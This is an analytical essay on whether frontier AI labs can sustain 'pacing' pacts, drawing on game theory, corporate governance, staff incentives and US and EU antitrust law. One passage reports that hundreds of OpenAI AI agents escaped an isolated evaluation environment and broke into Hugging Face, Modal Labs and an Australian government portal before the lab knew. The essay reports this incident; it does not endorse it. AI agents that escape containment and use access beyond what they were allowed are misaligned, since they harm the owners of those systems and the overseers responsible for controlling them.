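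In an extreme version of that second case, each of the five labs gets the full benefit of 60 only if all of them pace, and no benefit otherwise. A lab that breaks a pact among all five then lowers its own payoff from 46 to 4, so none wants to cheat or leave, and the pact needs no punishment. But if one lab stays out for good, the pact achieves nothing, and the four that pace get −14 each and would do better to stop.

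Signatories can protect themselves with a clause that releases them when an outsider comes within a set distance of the frontier. This makes signing less risky, much as OpenAI's adjustment clause protects a single company. But it also lets any outsider end the pact by getting close enough, and gives members that want to race a reason to exaggerate how close the outsider is. The release should therefore depend on tests run by somebody other than the members, and it should loosen the limits in steps, so that the labs can't all foresee a single quarter in which the limits end.

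## Looking inside each party

In the examples so far, each lab acts like a single person who chooses to pace or race and knows which it did. Grossman and Hart called their own version of this assumption extreme, and it describes AI developers poorly. A chief executive may sign a pact that directors, investors or engineers can undo, and its software may break the pact before anyone at the company knows.

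### Who can bind the company

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and it did so on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A competitor that had made a pact with the board on 17 November would have been dealing with mostly different directors five days later.

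Hart and Moore define ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset, which helps explain why the board lost. The board could shut employees out of OpenAI's computers, but Microsoft could give them other computers, and a research lab is worth little without its researchers. The board's decision therefore depended on the employees' support, even though they had no formal vote.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls the assumption that each side is a single actor "often radically misleading" and describes negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement with each other, and then each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Ratification covers any process needed to endorse or carry out the deal, with or without a formal vote, so engineers who refuse to implement a pact have in effect rejected it.

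A side's win-set is the set of agreements its constituents would accept. Suppose a pact requires a minimum number of months of testing before release. Lab A's investors will accept at most 4 months, and its safety staff will resign over anything below 2, so A's win-set runs from 2 to 4 months. Lab B's runs from 3 to 6. The labs can therefore agree on any period from 3 to 4 months. If A's investors lower their limit to 2.5 months, no deal is possible, even if the two chief executives want the same thing.

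A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If A's investors will accept at most 3 months and B's constituents will accept no less than 3, the only possible deal is 3 months. A's executives therefore have a reason to exaggerate how strict their investors are.

Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a negotiator promises something in good faith and the constituents refuse to deliver it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, and Congress didn't ratify the change. Iida (1996) modeled this formally in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* and found that incomplete information about domestic actors' preferences is crucial to explaining such failures. A negotiator who knew what the constituents would reject wouldn't promise it.

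A penalty in the pact helps here only if it influences the people who can reverse the decision. A fine on the company may make its directors reconsider, but it won't sway an engineer who would rather resign than comply. It also has no effect on a chief executive who already opposed the decision and lost the argument.

Stock market listings are now changing who those people are. SpaceX, which includes xAI, raised about $86 billion when it listed in June 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). By 9 June, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). It then delayed its plans, and Greg Brockman has said he thinks the company will be ready in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*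 (2026) on 26 October and planned to list in November.

New shareholders at Anthropic would struggle to vote down a pact that costs them money because, according to the Los Angeles Times, public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three directors, and its five trustees have no financial interest in the trust's special share. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 51 percent of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent.

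Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left. The trustees' support would therefore not be enough for another lab to rely on Anthropic's promise. The lab would also need to know what the founders think now and who would replace them.

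Directors also owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and Holland & Knight list these duties among the legal risks of pacing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. The law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing such a high offer, even if they thought Musk would run the site badly. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

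This leaves directors about as free to race as to slow down. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally protects an informed and disinterested decision about the balance unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so another lab or a worried member of the public can't. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, and could probably defend a short pause as good for the business in the long run. A charter therefore helps a company sign a pact but does little to stop it from leaving.

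What Anthropic tells investors may matter more than the charter. On Mowshowitz's reading, its filing treats pacing beyond embedded evaluators as something the whole industry must do together. It also presents the use of AI to improve AI as the core business plan, and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei's proposal would limit that use of AI, so investors who bought shares because of the plan would have reason to complain if he succeeded.

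A lab asked to sign should find out who can replace the other side's directors and try to get those people's consent as well as the chief executive's. It should also ask for notice of any reversal. A board committee like the one the White House Accord requires could relay that notice, though the accord gives the committee no stated power to stop the reversal.

### Staff and shareholders with interests of their own

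On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

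Senior executives also signed the letter, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so it doesn't show workers in revolt against their bosses. OpenAI itself responded that frontier development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Staff pressed their employers more clearly in another letter, described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, in which nearly a thousand employees urged Google and OpenAI to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of their AI.

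Still, the July letter shows that people at several labs want pacing to be possible, and Putnam's main case suggests that a pact might strengthen the people at each lab who already want to slow down. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that the other countries were demanding, and that the summit gave each minority enough influence to win. Germany and Japan kept their promises first, and President Carter still kept his more than six months later.

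Staff are also well placed to notice a breach. Suppose 200 people know that their lab is secretly racing, and each has a 0.2 percent chance per quarter of telling someone who passes it on to the other lab. The chance that at least one does so is

$$q=1-0.998^{200}\approx 0.33.$$

If cheating has a one-third chance of being discovered each quarter, pacing is worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.75 or more. But if only 20 people know about the cheating, that chance, $q$, falls to about 4 percent, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.96. In the running example, the lab is impatient enough that its discount factor would be only 0.95 even if the race could never end, so it would still cheat. Employees therefore protect a pact best when it limits something that takes many people, such as a large training run, but they offer little protection against a small team with a new method.

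People with shares in a lab have a financial reason to stay quiet, and a stock market listing makes those shares easier to sell. Many of the OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023 had been about to sell shares in an offer that his firing put at risk. The law also protects employees only partly. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities or within the company, but telling a competitor could breach a confidentiality agreement. A pact could name an inspector to receive reports and require each member to let its staff talk to that person.

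Shareholdings between companies complicate matters further. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and a stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings for the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also owns shares in Anthropic and recorded about $28.7 billion of unrealised AI-related gains in the same quarter.

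Suppose lab A owns a share $\sigma$ of lab B and counts that share of B's payoff as its own. Racing while B paces still brings A 6 more than pacing, but it costs B 12. A's net gain is therefore

$$6-12\sigma.$$

If A owns 27 percent of B, the gain falls from 6 to 2.76, and the value of $d^L$ needed to keep A in the pact falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If A owned half of B, it would have no reason to race. Treating A and B as separate parties, as the theory does, would then exaggerate the conflict between them.

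However, the effect works in only one direction, because B owns nothing in A. B still gains 6 by racing and still needs 0.50. Companies that hold real stakes in labs also have other interests. A company that owns part of one lab may want that lab to beat all the others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell computing power, and a lab that paces would probably buy less of it. But a cloud provider can see how much computing power its customer uses, which could help reveal a breach.

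Diversified investors are closer to the ideal case. An investor with equal stakes in both labs gains 6 and loses 12 when one of them races, so they prefer that both pace. Index funds could be in roughly that position if the labs go public, although they would have no vote at Anthropic.

### Breaches that the promisor discovers later

The theory is concerned with what a court can find out, and it assumes that each party knows its own actions. But in July 2026, OpenAI did not know that hundreds of its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment to carry out the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second victim. Holland & Knight call the incident the first verifiable case of a major lab losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

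Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on the 16th. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until the 20th, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack several days before OpenAI knew that its own software was the probable source. OpenAI also learned only afterwards that its agents had entered an Australian government portal.

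Nobody at OpenAI had to decide to attack anyone for this to happen, so a lab can break a pact even if everyone there means to keep it. The risk depends on the clause. A lab is unlikely to exceed a limit on training compute without noticing, because somebody has to assign thousands of chips to the job. A promise that models will stay out of other people's systems is easier to break unknowingly, and so is a limit on automated research if agents run many of the experiments.

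This weakens some of the substitutes for a court. A lab could publish an honest quarterly statement that it had kept the pact and be wrong, and a fraud case would usually fail because the lab believed what it wrote. Maskin and Tirole's challenge procedure has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a lab reveals that it has a secret model by refusing money offered in return for a ban on releasing it. A lab that doesn't know it has broken the pact will take the money, and the arbitrator will wrongly clear the lab.

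Penalties can still help, because people decide how securely to isolate a test and how carefully to read the logs. But penalizing a lab for whatever it finds also discourages it from looking. Suppose a lab loses 10 if others discover a breach, and they have a 40 percent chance of doing so. The lab then loses 4 on average by staying silent, so it will report itself only if it would lose less than 4 by reporting. A pact should therefore punish a breach much less if a member reports it promptly than if somebody else uncovers it, and should require members to keep logs so that ignorance isn't their best option.

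### When each lab trusts itself most

Well before these incidents, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies might underinvest in safety without foreseeing the results, and so "defect without intending to". They also stressed that a company acts on the payoffs it expects, which may differ from the real ones. In their model, cooperation depends partly on trust, defined as how likely a company thinks the other side is to cooperate.

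How much trust does the two-lab pact need? Suppose A thinks there is a chance $p$ that B will pace for as long as A does, and that otherwise B will race whatever A does. With a one-quarter detection lag, A does better to start by pacing if

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{1-d}{d}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, A needs to think the chance is at least 11 percent, since it risks one bad quarter for many good ones. At 0.6, A needs to think it is at least 67 percent. Labs that expect a long race can therefore take a chance on each other with less confidence that it will work out.

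Beliefs about danger are harder to deal with. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can be overconfident about its own systems' safety, and that cooperation becomes harder when companies disagree about the risks. A less cautious company sees less harm in racing, which gives more cautious ones less reason to trust it. Every lab could think it is the careful one. Anthropic, for example, has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

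Suppose each lab thinks that its own pacing adds only 4 to everyone's safety, because it is already careful, while the other's adds 20. The true figure is 12 for both. Mutual pacing still looks worth 10 to each lab, so both sign. But each lab now thinks that racing would give up only 4 in safety to gain 18 in competitive position, so the temptation to race rises from 6 to 14. The required value of $d^L$ rises from 0.50 to 0.70. With a four-quarter lag, the highest chance per quarter of the race ending at which the pact still holds falls from 11.5 percent to 3.7 percent.

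If each lab is wrong only about itself, the pact may never start. If each values its own pacing at 4 and the other's, correctly, at 12, mutual pacing appears to be worth 2, less than the 4 from racing. Both then refuse a deal that would really give them 10. Bargaining over terms can't fix this, because the labs disagree about whether there is anything to gain.

A lab that considers itself the most careful may never act on a promise to help a careful competitor, because it may never find one that qualifies. Askell and colleagues quote one such promise, OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

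Their paper recommends correcting false beliefs and opening development to more scrutiny. In a pact, one evaluator could run the same tests on every member and publish how often each lab's safeguards failed. A lab that failed as often as its competitors would find it harder to argue that only the competitors needed to slow down. Without such a comparison, each lab will tend to blame its own accidents on bad luck and the others' on recklessness or cheating.

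### Punishing accidents without ending the pact

Suppose each lab slips by accident in 5 percent of quarters, independently of the others, and the first slip ends the pact. With $n$ labs, the pact lasts on average

$$\frac{1}{1-0.95^{\,n}}\ \text{quarters}.$$

That is about ten quarters for two labs and 4.4 for five. Half of all two-lab pacts would end within seven quarters, and half of all five-lab pacts within three, even though nobody chose to cheat.

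Accidents change the labs' incentives only slightly. With a one-quarter lag, the discount factor that two labs need rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The threat still deters deliberate racing, but an accident soon makes the labs carry it out, and they then race forever. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop an error from starting a cycle of distrust.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can forgive without encouraging cheating. Their firms agree to restrict output but can't see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

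In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. When the price drops, they all understand that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway to preserve the incentive not to cheat in the future. If they excused each low price because nobody had cheated, cheating would have no consequence and they would all begin to do it.

Green and Porter think American rail freight in the 1880s worked roughly like this. With figures close to estimates for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms cooperate about 80 percent of the time. The price wars help keep the cartel going, though an observer might take them as a sign that it is failing.

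The same reasoning applies to the labs if they can't tell an accident from cheating. Suppose they race for $T$ quarters after any breach and then resume pacing. Let $a$ be the chance per quarter that at least one lab slips, which is 0.0975 for two labs, and assume that the slip itself doesn't change anyone's payoff. The labs pace for $1/a$ quarters on average before each punishment, so the share of time they spend pacing is

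$$\frac{1}{1+aT}.$$

To see what remains of deterrence, let $W$ be how much more the pact is worth to each lab than permanent racing. Since pacing brings 6 more per quarter than racing, and punishment interrupts it,

$$W=\frac{6}{1-d+a\,d\,(1-d^T)}.$$

A lab that deliberately races for one quarter raises the chance of punishment from $a$ to 1, so its expected loss is $(1-a)\,d\,(1-d^T)\,W$. To deter racing, this loss must exceed the 6 the lab gains. The results below use $d = 0.95$ and a one-quarter lag.

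| Quarters of racing after a breach | Expected loss from cheating once, two labs | Share of time two labs pace | Share of time five labs pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 91% | 82% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 84% | 69% |
| 4 | 14.2 | 72% | 52% |
| 8 | 21.3 | 56% | 36% |
| Permanent | 36.1 | None after the first breach | None after the first breach |

Punishing cheating with one quarter of racing is too lenient for two labs, because a lab would gain 6 by cheating and lose only 4.7. Two quarters are enough to deter cheating, and they let the labs spend 84 percent of their time pacing, compared with 56 percent under an eight-quarter punishment. But the shorter punishment leaves a thinner margin, because the loss from cheating is 8.5 instead of 21.3. If a promising discovery made one quarter of secret racing worth 10 instead of 6, two quarters of punishment would no longer deter it, but eight would.

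With five labs, one quarter without mutual pacing would be enough in theory, because each lab would lose 42. But in Green and Porter's model, firms can't identify a cheater, and they expect each other to compete after a low price. Five labs that could talk would probably agree to overlook the breach, for the same reasons that collapse was an empty threat in a large pact.

An investigation could spare the labs most of these punishments by separating accidents from deliberate breaches. But a cheater may claim to have had an accident, just as Putnam expects negotiators to present voluntary defections as involuntary. Suppose the investigator always clears a lab that had a genuine accident and wrongly clears a cheater with probability $m$. A two-quarter punishment still deters cheating if $m$ is below about 46 percent, and a four-quarter punishment does so if $m$ is below about 72 percent. Forgiving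 each lab's first breach without investigation is worse, because a lab could then breach once on purpose and go unpunished.

Forgiveness also affects how hard the labs try to avoid accidents. Weak demand is nobody's fault in Green and Porter's model, but a lab can prevent some accidents by spending more on containment. Suppose one of the two labs could cut its own accident rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. That improvement is worth about 0.90 a quarter to the lab if a breach brings eight quarters of racing, but 0.36 if it brings two. If the other lab excuses every accident, the pact gives the lab no reason to pay for the improvement. The pact should therefore impose some penalty even for a genuine accident.

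A pact can also reduce the number of punishments by asking for less restraint. Green and Porter note that the best cartel arrangement gives up some profit in normal times in return for rarer and shorter price wars. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter 1981) finds that the best achievable restraint never increases, and may fall, as the number of firms grows or demand becomes less predictable. It approaches zero as the number of firms grows without bound. For a safety pact, this favours a limit that members can easily stay under, especially if there are many members or the evidence is poor. A lab that plans to use 80 percent of its compute allowance will rarely exceed it by mistake and has less to gain by exceeding it on purpose.

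## Checking whether the pact is lawful under competition law

The railroads that Green and Porter studied could run their cartel openly because Congress didn't pass the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, until 1890. AI developers are subject to that law. If they agree to pace development, their customers get better models later than they otherwise would and can sue. Even if no court ever rules against it, a lab has to count the expected cost of lawsuits when it decides whether a pact is worth keeping.

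### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that separate companies made an agreement, written or not, and that it restrained trade unreasonably. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the two main tests of reasonableness.

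Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their justification or effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described this as a three-step process. First, the plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

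The choice of test could decide a case about pacing. Under the per se rule, the labs couldn't defend themselves by proving that a model was dangerous. Under the rule of reason, they could argue that customers buy more AI when they trust it. The plaintiffs would probably reply that the labs could have shared safety research while each set its own pace. Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction between agreeing to slow down together and investing jointly in safety while each lab decides its own timeline.

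The most useful precedent for the labs is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because some restraints in college sport are "essential if the product is to be available at all". Teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. Labs might similarly argue that nobody will be able to sell advanced AI for long if it causes a disaster. But the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason, because the Court found no adequate justification for the television limits.

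*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a much worse precedent for the developers. An engineering society had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026) quotes this passage in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry.

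Felstead also sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI differs in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, so the difference is mostly scale.

Another commentator, Lawrence, argues that restraints that prevent a catastrophe can be lawful. Labs could try to fit this argument to the rule of reason by claiming that customers would lose far more products if a disaster led governments to shut down the industry than they would through a short delay. The labs would still need evidence that the disaster was likely and that the delay would help prevent it. They might have such evidence for a pause after a model fails a specific test, but it would be harder to find for a permanent limit on training compute.

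### How exposure rises with commitment

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing, which Felstead uses to compare legal risks. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, pauses work on similar models and doesn't publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, and they also pause work on similar models and withhold related research.
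4. The developers investigate the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on what connects one lab's failed test to another lab's pause. If the public merely expects labs to pause and each lab decides for itself, the labs have made no agreement. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this voluntary version.

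In one version of the pact, each lab signs its own contract with the same outside auditor. Each lab promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Although the labs sign nothing with each other, a court might still treat the contracts as a coordinated restraint, because a failure at one lab reduces output at the others. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests with no room for discretion would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.

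A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. The labs promise to commission tests, report failures and stop specified work, so a plaintiff can prove the agreement by producing the contract. Felstead says a court could well treat this as a horizontal output restriction (one between direct competitors) and condemn it per se.

Alaga and Schuett also consider a law that requires pausing. Labs that obey such a law don't violate antitrust law, even though they pause at the same time and for the same reason.

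| Version of the scheme | What makes a second lab pause | Likely position under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Common auditor | Its contract with the auditor | Uncertain, with an argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | Its contract with the other labs | Serious risk of per se illegality |
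| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | No violation |

Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective, but also establish the existence and terms of an agreement. This is a problem for anyone designing a pact, because in the two-lab example the legally safest version, voluntary pausing, leaves both labs racing.

The labs could jointly ask the government for the legal requirement. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly petition it, even for a rule that would restrict competition. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval by government employees gave oil companies no immunity from antitrust law. The president's signature on the White House Accord wouldn't protect the labs if they later added a joint limit on training.

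### Parallel conduct and agreement

Competitors often do the same thing without agreeing to do so. If one lab delays a model after a security incident and another then delays its own, each may have learned that its systems were unsafe. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit can't proceed on parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. Plaintiffs must also allege facts that suggest an agreement.

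A court can find an agreement without a meeting or a signature. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients and asking each to impose restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors did so, and the Court held that joining the plan while knowing that it called for joint action was enough to establish an agreement.

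That case makes conditional promises risky. If lab A announces that it will pace when lab B does, and B then paces, a plaintiff could call this an offer and an acceptance. OpenAI's old promise to help a safety-conscious competitor raises a related problem. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's consent, but would presumably need that consent to assist it.

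Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this theory on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they rely on no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. In their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei making the proposal and the heads of the other labs accepting it.

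Under the plaintiffs' theory, a lab also strengthens the case against itself by asking whether a pact is lawful. Amodei asked for a waiver, Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that talks were already under way. In the complaint, the plaintiffs cite the request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent.

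The suit seeks treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' proven losses) and an injunction. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) says the injunction would bar joint limits on computing power, training, release dates and the pace of development. Each company could still take safety measures on its own, and the plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down independently.

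No court had ruled on the claims when the suit became public. The plaintiffs face an obvious difficulty because the executives endorsed an idea, but no published text commits their companies to a slower pace. To win damages, the subscribers would have to show that the companies made a definite agreement and that it made the subscriptions less valuable. A signed pact with quarterly compute reports would give future plaintiffs much of the evidence missing from this case.

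### The dispute over exemptions

Amodei and Lehane seem to disagree about whether AI companies need an exemption, but both could be right because they are mostly discussing different activities. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei wants the government to enable talks between labs and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He is referring to talks about coordinating the pace of development. Lehane said that OpenAI needs no waiver for its current work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that those talks appear to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow or halt development.

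NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Lehane compared the talks to the airline industry, where competitors help one another on safety. The comparison supports sharing news of a dangerous fault, but it is little help in judging whether airlines could lawfully agree to buy fewer planes.

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, not just a narrow waiver, to cover a coordinated slowdown.

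Current and former officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared regulation combined with an exemption to digging a moat. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of three others:

- Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks the existing framework can accommodate coordination on safety. He said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.
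- Jonathan Kanter, who held the post before him under President Biden, says companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. In his view, legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.
- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, says existing laws already deal with dangerous or unvetted products, and that AI has no exemption from them.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, calls the companies' coordination a cartel. The charge is partly right, because a pacing pact restricts output much as a cartel does. The pact could also save its members a lot of money on training, whether or not it improved safety.

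But Ferguson's moat argument applies to some pacts more than others. A pact that binds only its signatories exposes the leaders to more competition because outsiders can catch up, as the earlier example showed. It becomes a moat if the leaders also secure rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share this worry.

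Industries have used safety standards to exclude competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code, and the Supreme Court upheld their liability. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that industries have long justified anticompetitive standards on safety grounds. Most of the report's panel opposed a formal exemption but wanted agency guidance. One member objected even to weighing safety against lost competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do.

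Kanter and Woodward give more reassurance to labs that want to share test results than to labs that want to agree on how fast to develop their models. Neither has said that competitors may make such an agreement. A drafter therefore has to work out which parts of the pact need legal protection, and the pending measures would mainly protect information sharing.

### Measures pending in December 2026

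Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. As of 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's contents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The exemption was therefore not yet law, and it was unclear whether the final text would include it.

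Even if Congress passes the carve-out as reported, it won't allow a joint limit on training. But it could shorten the detection lag for some dangers, since one lab could tell another about an escaped model without fearing a lawsuit. Congress passed a similar exemption in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate collaboration on AI security risks.

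The federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors are also unfinished. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the 2000 version in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidance and took comments until 24 April. They were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and don't appear to have issued one by early December. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may support new ones even though he dislikes exemptions.

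Bringing back the old text wouldn't help the leading labs much. As Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains, the text contained a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. Another zone covered joint research where at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. A pact among most frontier developers would probably fail both tests, and one small enough to pass them would leave out many developers.

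A lab could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Woodward's invitation suggests that the department would consider such a request, but it is unclear whether any lab has made one. A favourable letter would cover only the conduct the lab described, and the department could change its mind later.

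Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than one might conclude from the argument over waivers. One route, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research, and members that notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead thinks joint testing would often qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, and he suggests Congress amend it to allow time-limited, reviewable pauses with specific safety triggers.

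The act also protects standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures, but it doesn't extend this protection to the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify if three leading labs controlled it, and the labs would remain exposed even if it did.

The agencies' guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents and under their own states' laws, and Felstead points out that federal decisions not to enforce don't bind them. Democrats gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. The results don't show how those officials will view AI pacts, but a lab that has satisfied the Trump administration may still have to satisfy officials who opposed that administration.

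### The European rule and the car-emissions case

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control technical development, a description that closely fits pacing. A concerted practice can be looser than a contract, so the article may cover labs that exchange plans and adjust to one another, even if they promise nothing.

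The European Commission applied this rule to carmakers in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about cleaning diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets.

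A compute cap resembles the agreed tank size, since both stop competitors from using technology they already have. The purposes are very different, because the carmakers avoided making cleaner products and the labs would be trying to avoid harm. Under Article 101(3), the labs could try to use that difference to justify their agreement. They would have to prove four things:

- the pact improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
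- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction is indispensable to achieving it;
- the pact doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

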